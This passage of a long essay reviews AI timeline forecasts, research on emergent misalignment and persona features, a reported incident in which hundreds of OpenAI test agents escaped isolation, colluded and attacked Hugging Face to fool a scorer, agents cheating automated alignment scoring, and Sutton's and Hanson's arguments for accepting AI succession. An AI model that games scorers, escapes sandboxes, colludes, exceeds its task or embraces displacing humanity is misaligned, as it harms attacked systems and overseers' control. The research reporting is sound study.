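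NVIDIA's next top card, the RTX 2080 Ti, went on sale in 2018. Guru3D's *The Turing GPU* lists it at $999, or $1,199 for NVIDIA's own slightly faster edition. It contains 544 "tensor cores", circuits that do little except multiply grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network needs. Each core does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick of the chip's clock, and the cheaper card ticks 1.545 billion times a second:

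544 × 128 × 1.545 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.08 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

So in 2018 a $999 card could do 10¹⁴ operations a second, provided they were matrix multiplications on 16-bit numbers. According to the specifications in the University of Tübingen's *Rtx 2080 ti*, the card is half as fast if it keeps its running totals in 32 bits, as engineers usually prefer when training a network. It does only 13.4 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second.

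By the 32-bit standard, a card first passed 10¹⁴ floating-point operations a second in January 2025, when NVIDIA launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. That is about $1,050 in 1999 dollars, though shops often charged far more and the buyer still needed a computer to put it in. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) equates Moravec's 100 million MIPS with only about 3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations a second. This conversion gives an intermediate date, since a $699 card offered that speed in 2020. By any of these standards, Moravec's date of about 2030 for the processor was slightly too late.

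Moravec was much less accurate about memory. In 1998 he estimated that a brain stores about 100 million megabytes, and he thought customer demand would keep computers at roughly one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second. The RTX 2080 Ti has 11,264 megabytes, about one nine-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

Moravec lost some confidence in his chart shortly before it proved correct. Grace notes that in 2009 he wrote that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. She knew of no evidence for the slowdown. She estimated that in 2015 anyone could run hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power for about $3 an hour, less than almost any employer in a rich country pays a person. If his figures were right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the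 robot revolution".

Grace also doubted Moravec's $1,000 threshold. A machine that replaced someone earning $50 an hour and lasted three years would be worth about $1 million to its owner, so an employer would have no reason to wait for the price to fall to $1,000. By her reasoning, sufficient hardware became affordable more than a decade before his date, but no one had developed a machine mind to run on it.

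### The price of training

Moravec gave the factory computers that would train his robots perhaps 1,000 times a robot's own power, but he did not estimate how much calculation the training would take. His figure for the brain allows a rough comparison. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a person who reaches the age of thirty has performed

10¹⁴ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²³ operations.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, some 200 times more. (OpenAI has never published the number.) At 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's $1,000 computer would need about 6,300 years for that training, and his factory supercomputer a little over six years. Finishing in three months would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 25,000 of the $1,000 computers running without a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has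 said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a chart of falling prices could not have shown when a company would decide to spend that much.

Some people have noticed that Moravec's dates are still close to some current forecasts of human-level AI. He allowed about ten years between a cheap enough computer and a working robot, and ten years after 2017 or 2018 is 2027 or 2028. If human-level AI does arrive in 2028, the agreement with his chart will be partly luck, because he meant the decade for programmers working on cheap machines, and the AI will come out of data centres that cost billions of dollars.

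The factor of 200 does not show that networks learn 200 times less efficiently than brains. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the figure Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*, it performs about 10²⁵ in thirty years, and the factor falls to two. The comparison also counts the brain's operations only from birth, which leaves out everything evolution had already done. GPT-4 can answer basic questions on nearly every subject in dozens of languages, which no thirty-year-old can, but it is worse than most thirty-year-olds at many other things. OpenAI can also run many copies of the trained model.

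In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when AI could transform the economy by estimating how much computation it would take to train. One of her estimates was the amount a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. She thought it unlikely that so little would be enough, gave more weight to larger estimates, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040. GPT-4 was trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and did not transform the economy, so she was right to doubt that estimate. Like Moravec, she based her forecast on the brain's computation and the price of computing over time, but she also accounted for training, which is the expensive part.

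### Mathematics before housework

Moravec predicted generations of robots that would begin with simple chores in 2010 and end with reasoning in 2040, but these abilities have arrived out of order. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist, told Nautilus in 2026 that humanoid robots still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. More than a hundred companies are making such robots, he said, but hardly anyone has put them to useful work.

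Office work is much further along. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge how well AI models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's occupation catalogue. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 the best models will do most such tasks to a barely acceptable standard 88 to 97 percent of the time. The study included only tasks a language model could attempt, so its results cover the part of the economy where machines are strongest.

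Moravec's 1998 picture of machine ability as a rising flood has held up better than his list of robot generations. He expected machines to match people early at theorem proving, and last at hand-eye coordination, locomotion and social interaction. Theorem proving did come well before hand-eye coordination. But robots can now do backflips, and since 2025 there has been good evidence that a language model can pass for a person in a short conversation. Of the three skills he expected to take longest, people keep a clear lead only in the use of their hands.

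That lead may not last. Companies can spend money to reduce the shortage of recorded examples that holds robots back, and the robotics conference Goldberg attended in China included a garment-folding competition. But in 2026, sixteen years after Moravec's date for the first general household robot, the abilities he expected to fund everything else are among the last to arrive.

### Twenty years away

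In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether dated forecasts should be ignored altogether. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. They reduced each of these dates to a single year and compared how far in the future that year was when the prediction was made.

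More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, which is the most damaging result because it suggests that knowledge of the field had not helped anyone pick a date. Current predictions also resembled those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, as a popular joke claims.

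The sample has serious weaknesses, though. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the same collection, with 65 individual forecasts, and found that 46 came from just three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people a blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked with Yudkowsky's institute and knew those circles well. They might have found quite different predictions if they had moved among machine learning specialists. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish a date than people who don't, so any such collection will tend to make the field look more optimistic than it was.

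In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the largest group was right, though its forecast is rarely quoted.

The searchers found only three forecasts by individuals published between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two and the computer scientist David Waltz made the third, and both men based their forecasts on trends in computer power. Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to one narrow job, and had little to do with human-level AI.

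Muehlhauser also looked for people who had good reasons to doubt the early optimism. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report that most researchers ignored or misrepresented, and Muehlhauser judges his criticisms largely correct. Dreyfus often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. If he is read that way, he was right about hand-written programs and was not objecting to machines of other designs.

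Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job and groups of components perform each function together. That is a fair description of a trained neural network. Shannon thought such a machine would be very difficult to invent and gave no date for it. Simon and Minsky, who did give dates, assumed that the existing kind of program would keep improving.

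### Current forecasts

Current forecasts for human-level AI run from "already here" to the end of the century, and much of the disagreement is about what the term means. The table below gives median dates, by which the forecasters think there is a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. The AI Futures Project is a small group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Metaculus combines the estimates of anyone who registers. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares a panel of experts with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

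| Forecaster | What the machine must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Replace every programmer at an AI company | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general" AI | Pass a set of tests that includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "general" AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test and hard exams, and assemble a model car from its instructions | October 2032 |
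| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Outdo a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

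Two of these dates come from the same people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September, researchers expected machines to do every task by 2042 and every occupation to be automatable only in 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which discusses an earlier round with the same gap, suggests that the later date allows time for the economy to adopt the machines. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier questionnaire told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Perhaps people are more likely to picture specific jobs, such as plumbing, when asked about "every occupation" than about "every task". The two wordings produced answers 56 years apart, far more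 than the forecast date has moved since the survey began.

The median predicted date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, in 2024. Forecasts in Good's day moved later as the years passed, but these have moved earlier, cutting the predicted wait from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. An 18-year wait falls within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found many failed predictions.

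The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies. It says that people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented. These people know the most about the newest models and have the most money at stake in them.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI model would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The same superforecasters chose 2047 for AI that beats strong professionals in every desk job. They evidently think AI will take nearly twenty years to get from a day's programming to the rest of office work. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter gap because it thinks automated programmers would speed up AI research.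 This is Good's intelligence explosion, and the two groups' dates differ largely because they disagree about it.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside their training, at least as well as a trained person. About 22 percent thought such AI already existed, and 4 percent thought it impossible. Just over half thought it would take a fundamental discovery, which was McCarthy's position in his argument with Moravec. The poll is too small to be conclusive, but it shows that people may never agree on when human-level AI arrived.

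### A correct date would not confirm a takeover

If everyone agreed in 2029 that machines can do the intellectual work a person can, Kurzweil's prediction of parity would be confirmed, but people could still own the machines, decide what they work on and switch them off. Testing a prediction of succession would require other evidence, such as who can overrule whom, who holds property, and whether people could stop using the machines if they wanted to.

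The forecasters based their predictions of parity and of succession on different arguments. Moravec took his date for parity from the price of computation, but he derived the machines' eventual takeover from a bankrupt company and from competition in the asteroid belt. A graphics card that meets his price target is not evidence for either of those arguments. Succession could also come before parity. Butler, writing about steam engines, thought people would end up serving machines because they could no longer live without them.

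Most researchers who expect human-level AI do not expect to lose control of it, even if it surpasses them at every task. Portfolio reports that the median respondent in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The average was about 18 percent, because a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25 percent or more. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and the question leaves out any succession that people would welcome.

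## Whether makers can set the motives of machines they train

The assumed form of the machine matters most in forecasts of what machines will want, because their motives depend heavily on how people make them. A chart of computer prices, by contrast, is the same whatever programs the computers will run. Moravec expected engineers to write his robots' motives and get them roughly right, so that the handover would be peaceful. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried that engineers would write the motives slightly wrong and that the machine would follow them literally. A third expectation, which Yudkowsky later adopted and Moravec came close to in 2026, is that training gives machines motives that nobody wrote.

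Anyone who holds the third view can't check a machine's goal by reading its code. But they can train two identical copies of a machine slightly differently and compare how the copies behave. Since 2025 researchers have run many such experiments on language models.

### How a language model gets a character

In pre-training, the first stage of making a language model, the network's only task is to predict how a piece of text continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. A network that has learned something about friendship and ambition will predict David's lukewarm reference better than one that hasn't. After training on enough text, the network can continue the words of a kind doctor, a swindler or a robot from a film.

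Developers then train the network further on conversations between a user and an assistant, using examples, rewards or both. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think this stage mainly picks out and refines one of the many characters the network can already imitate. In their view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

Suppose the network starts out treating the assistant as 98 percent likely to be a careful programmer and 2 percent likely to be a saboteur. A careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1 program out of 100, and a saboteur in 50 out of 100. One training example with a hole raises the probability of a saboteur to

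(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51,

and a second raises it to 98 percent. If the user had asked for a faulty program to use in a lesson, either character would have supplied one, and the probability would stay at 2 percent. These figures are invented, and a real network needs far more examples, but they show why the apparent reason for writing bad code could matter more than the code itself.

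This account would explain some odd results. A model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that Anthropic's training rewarded any such goal. The model had probably picked it up from writing about AI takeover, so the warnings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have shaped its idea of a dangerous AI's goals. But the researchers had already told the model that it had a secret goal, and the model only had to name it.

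Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The network might have aims of its own and play the assistant only to serve those aims. Long training by reward on difficult tasks could also teach it habits that no character in human writing has.

### A lesson in bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* summarises the version of the work that Nature published in January 2026. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of its answers stated that humanity should be enslaved to AI. The researchers called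 this effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The security flaws in the code therefore cannot be the whole cause.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it did not require training on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on bad advice in any one field made the model misbehave in others, while training on good advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers made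 the model misbehave slightly more than obviously wrong ones did.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers without giving them any to copy. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, yet several still became broadly misaligned. Some took on a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training easily brings out such a character because the network has already learned it.

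They looked for that character inside GPT-4o with a tool that separates the network's internal activity into about two million features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had the strongest influence. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that such characters exist before fine-tuning. It reports one small set of internal patterns shared by four unrelated kinds of training data. Blocking those patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it as high as 45.4 percent.

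Researchers still disagree about what happens to the character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the network's ability to keep different characters apart. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned and others as well aligned, so a maker can't find out what a model is like by asking it.

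These experiments all used training data that researchers had made bad on purpose, and more ordinary data has weaker effects. Wang and colleagues found that answers written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to start with. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably corrupt it, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same material did. Training on stories about villains therefore seems to have much less effect than training on replies a villain would give.

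The misalignment is also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues removed it completely with about 200 good examples. Makers can evidently change a model's character a great deal with a few thousand examples and reverse the change with a few hundred, if they notice that something is wrong. But they cannot yet change one trait and be sure that the others will stay the same. A programmer editing a line of Moravec's hand-written motives would expect to be sure of this.

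### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. (Cotra is the forecaster who estimated the cost of training; she now works at METR, which evaluates AI models.) They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

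Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

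Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard about smiles applies closely to this case. Two rules could fit a record of successful training, "solve the task" and "get the scorer to pass you". They lead to the same behaviour as long as the task is possible and the scorer is accurate, but not when the task is impossible. OpenAI also found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. Only the second rule, which no engineer wrote or wanted, fits those examples.

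Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their task. Yet over 90 percent of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly joined in, because they expected the shared research to be useful and tended to help their peers. A few refused, and one wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical". Excessive obedience can't explain why most joined in, since the agents knew they were going beyond their instructions.

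Bostrom's instrumental convergence fits some of the agents' behaviour, such as acquiring access and information that would help with almost any goal. But to learn something for the group, some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, which a machine that cared only about its own score would not do.

The behaviour also depended heavily on the agents' surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the systems around it during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The weights were the same in both cases, so they do not determine this kind of motive on their own. It is encouraging that instructions can suppress the behaviour so well, but this also makes a model's good conduct in one setting weak evidence about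 its conduct in another.

OpenAI made that measurement itself, and the outside investigators did not check its report. They looked mainly at one week of activity by agents from one test, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The company had also left out several safeguards it uses in its public products. The incident is therefore good evidence that training can produce such behaviour, but it can't reliably show how common the behaviour is.

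METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants independent researchers to trace the "motives" behind the worst ones to the training that produced them. Tracing motives can be difficult even when the agents wrote down their reasoning. Early coverage said the agents had broken in to steal answers, and investigators needed more than a thousand transcripts to conclude that they were mostly targeting the scorer.

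### Knowing what people want

Writers who imagined hand-written goals also worried that nobody could write down what people value in enough detail. Training has largely avoided this problem, because models learn ordinary human standards from text without anyone defining them.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 places to make 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each situation, and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each average rating. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. In a repeat with newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of the participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent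 and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96 percent.

The comparison was a little unfair, since the model had to guess the average rating while people gave their own opinions. Someone who can't bear phone calls on buses would count as inaccurate, even if they knew that most people don't mind. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate what is appropriate are mostly reporting a shared standard. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of prayer books. The study also covers American manners, which are much simpler than the question of how machines should use power.

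Matthew Barnett, who bet Hanson that AI would arrive before ems, argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people now have a usable description of human values before any superintelligence exists. That description is a model they can question, and developers could use its judgements as a target when they train other machines. Yudkowsky's institute had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and Barnett does not claim otherwise.

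Barnett accepts Yudkowsky's old distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it. The agents that called the attack unethical and still joined it illustrate that distinction. His argument removes the obstacle of describing the target, but not the problem of getting a machine to pursue it. Using a model as the target also brings back the problem of the scorer, because a machine that trains hard against another model's judgements may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Strimling and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model might miss what the first one missed.

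### Machines that correct other machines

The best recent evidence that makers can control a machine's motives comes from an attempt to automate the repair of known faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten faults that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and cheating on tasks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about half an hour, and submit the model for scoring. The rules forbade agents to copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

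The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one each method closed. If a model told the truth 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method closed half of the gap. Each fault had between three and five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results by multiplying them and taking the matching root. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third would score

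(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4,

well below the ordinary average of 0.57. If it made no progress on one test, it scored zero, so an agent could not win by improving the easy tests and neglecting the rest.

For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. But the improvements were often far from complete. In two of the runs on flattery, the best methods closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

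Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising their own methods, which covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so the same budget buys many more attempts from agents.

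Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, because agents had tried to cheat, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents did not try hard to hide what they did, and a more determined agent might have tampered with the scoring.

Another experiment tested a version of the old idea that machines will design their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So a model can do much of the work of aligning a slightly stronger one, at least by this measure. However, the early version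 had already had some alignment training, and the final score came from the same audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the results.

All these results depend on someone having thought to test for the fault. OpenAI built its test for attacks on surrounding systems only after the July incident. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements last through extensive training by reward on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents had picked up their cheating.

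### Control and succession

If makers never learn to set motives reliably, machines might take power against the makers' wishes, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom fear. Bad motives alone would not be enough, because the machines would also have to keep that power after people noticed. In July, OpenAI's staff stopped the tests and locked away the main model's weights. The agents had been trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not report any plan to displace humanity. The slow response is more concerning than the agents' aims. A team at OpenAI had seen agents communicating without permission in late May, but the people who handled the first security problem in early July did not know how important this was.

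Reliable control over machines' motives would not rule out succession either. Butler and Kaczynski expected people to hand over their work and decisions to machines that served them well, and well-behaved machines would make that more tempting. Control would also leave the choice to whoever trains the machines, and a maker who agreed with Sutton that people should not resist succession could deliberately train them to take over.

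For forecasters who expect machines to escape control, the important question is whether makers' control will improve as fast as the machines' abilities. Chen and colleagues fear that it may not, because the most serious faults may appear only when agents work for days, and each attempt to find and fix them would then take much longer than half an hour. The July incident gives some support to that fear, because OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had done an exceptionally large amount of reasoning on their tasks.

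## Whether machine successors would be humanity's heirs

Even if developers could choose machines' motives exactly, they would still have to decide whether to let the machines take humanity's place. Moravec and Minsky called the machines our children, which makes succession sound like an ordinary change of generations. Whether "children" fits depends on what the machines would inherit from us, which would be very different for a copied brain, a hand-written program and a trained network.

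### Sutton's argument

Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* revived the case for computation, is now the best-known scientist arguing for succession. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a 2015 talk in which he supposed that everything fails and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it was so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence". Moravec had used the same phrase in *Robot*, where he advised people to bow out once they could no longer contribute. Sutton wanted people to plan for the handover. Turing Post quotes him as saying that enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors, and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

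In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him for his reasoning, and he gave it in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

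Sutton concluded that AI, or people augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity. All four steps of his argument are about what will happen, and he agreed that the result could be good or bad, so he needs other reasons to welcome it.

One of his reasons draws on the history of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds, which he counts as one of the universe's four great stages. He told Patel that people, animals and plants are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds differ because their makers understand them and can therefore change them on purpose. He thinks people should be proud of bringing this about. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride,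 and a sense of adventure".

This reason fits hand-written programs much better than it fits the trained networks people have built. Engineers can make and copy a trained network without being able to say how it works, so it is a replicator by Sutton's definition.

Sutton does not think today's language models are the right kind of learner. He defines intelligence as achieving goals in a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, where an agent learns which actions lead to what, whereas a language model learns what a person would say. He told Patel that a language model has no real goal and that nothing unexpected in a conversation changes it. Patel objected that developers already add training by reward, and that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad. He asked why developers could not start from a language model and let it learn from experience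 afterwards. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to calculation than to finding out how the physical world behaves, and that researchers who start from human knowledge have always failed to move beyond it.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that agents must keep learning because the world is far more complex than any mind in it. They say an agent can have only a rough approximation of the world, tuned to the part it is in, so it has to learn again when it moves on. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes a packed hall at MIT for Sutton's talk on the architecture he has in mind.

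The machine Sutton wants would inherit less from humanity than a language model does. It would learn mostly from its own experience and keep revising whatever its makers gave it at the start. Sutton sees a danger in this kind of change for the machines themselves. He told Patel that an AI might send out a copy to study some distant subject and then merge with it again, but that the copy could bring back viruses or hidden goals that "can warp you and change you". If an AI cannot be sure of staying itself after merging with its own copy, it seems unlikely to preserve human wishes for long.

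### Offspring by choice

Sutton told Patel that whether to regard AIs as part of humanity is "our choice". He said we could call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they are not us and be horrified. He is partly right, because people do choose their heirs. A childless woman can leave her house to a friend who is nothing like her. But the house is hers to give, and the friend gets it after she dies. In many legal systems, an heir who kills her to get it forfeits it.

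Patel made a different objection, that even if the machines count as family, people still need to know what they will be like. The Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were somebody's grandchildren. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs, and that how someone feels about change depends on how good they think things are now. He thinks they are "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution would replace him.

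Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton then accepted the general idea and added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

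That condition is hard to reconcile with his four steps. Succession is voluntary only if people can refuse it, but according to the first step nobody can refuse on humanity's behalf, and according to the fourth, power goes to the most intelligent whether or not anyone agrees. Sutton would presumably answer that individuals can still make choices in their own lives. Moravec told Platt something similar about buying robots, and both answers are weak because one person cannot consent for others.

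Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a Toronto conference in 2023, proposed treating some AIs as citizens rather than tools, though not self-driving cars. Sutton thought people and AIs could cooperate despite having different goals, as people already do, and he considered it unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves. But citizens live together peacefully partly because none is strong enough to ignore all the others, and Sutton's fourth step implies that this would not last.

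### Descendants who disagree with us

Hanson thinks people hold machines to a standard they never apply to their own families. Parents influence their children for a few years, and then each generation changes its culture as it likes. The values of our distant descendants may appal us, as ours would have appalled most people in the Middle Ages, but we do not try to prevent this by controlling our great-grandchildren. Hanson therefore asks why anyone should insist that digital minds keep our values forever, and he thinks forcing them to would look a lot like slavery.

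He also has a reason to prefer digital minds. He believes the world's dominant culture is drifting into habits that cannot sustain it, and sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign. Digital minds could multiply so quickly that competition would soon weed out such habits.

The comparison with great-grandchildren is strong against anyone who objects only to change. It is weaker against someone who worries about how fast the change would come. Suppose that each generation keeps 90 percent of its parents' values. After ten generations,

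0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

of the original values remain. Ten human generations take about 250 years. Caplan's criticism of Hanson assumed roughly a hundred em generations a year, and at that rate ten generations take about five weeks. Hanson could answer that the values end up in the same place either way. But nobody lives through 250 years of human change, whereas people would live through those five weeks, with their property and safety depending on minds that no longer shared most of their values.

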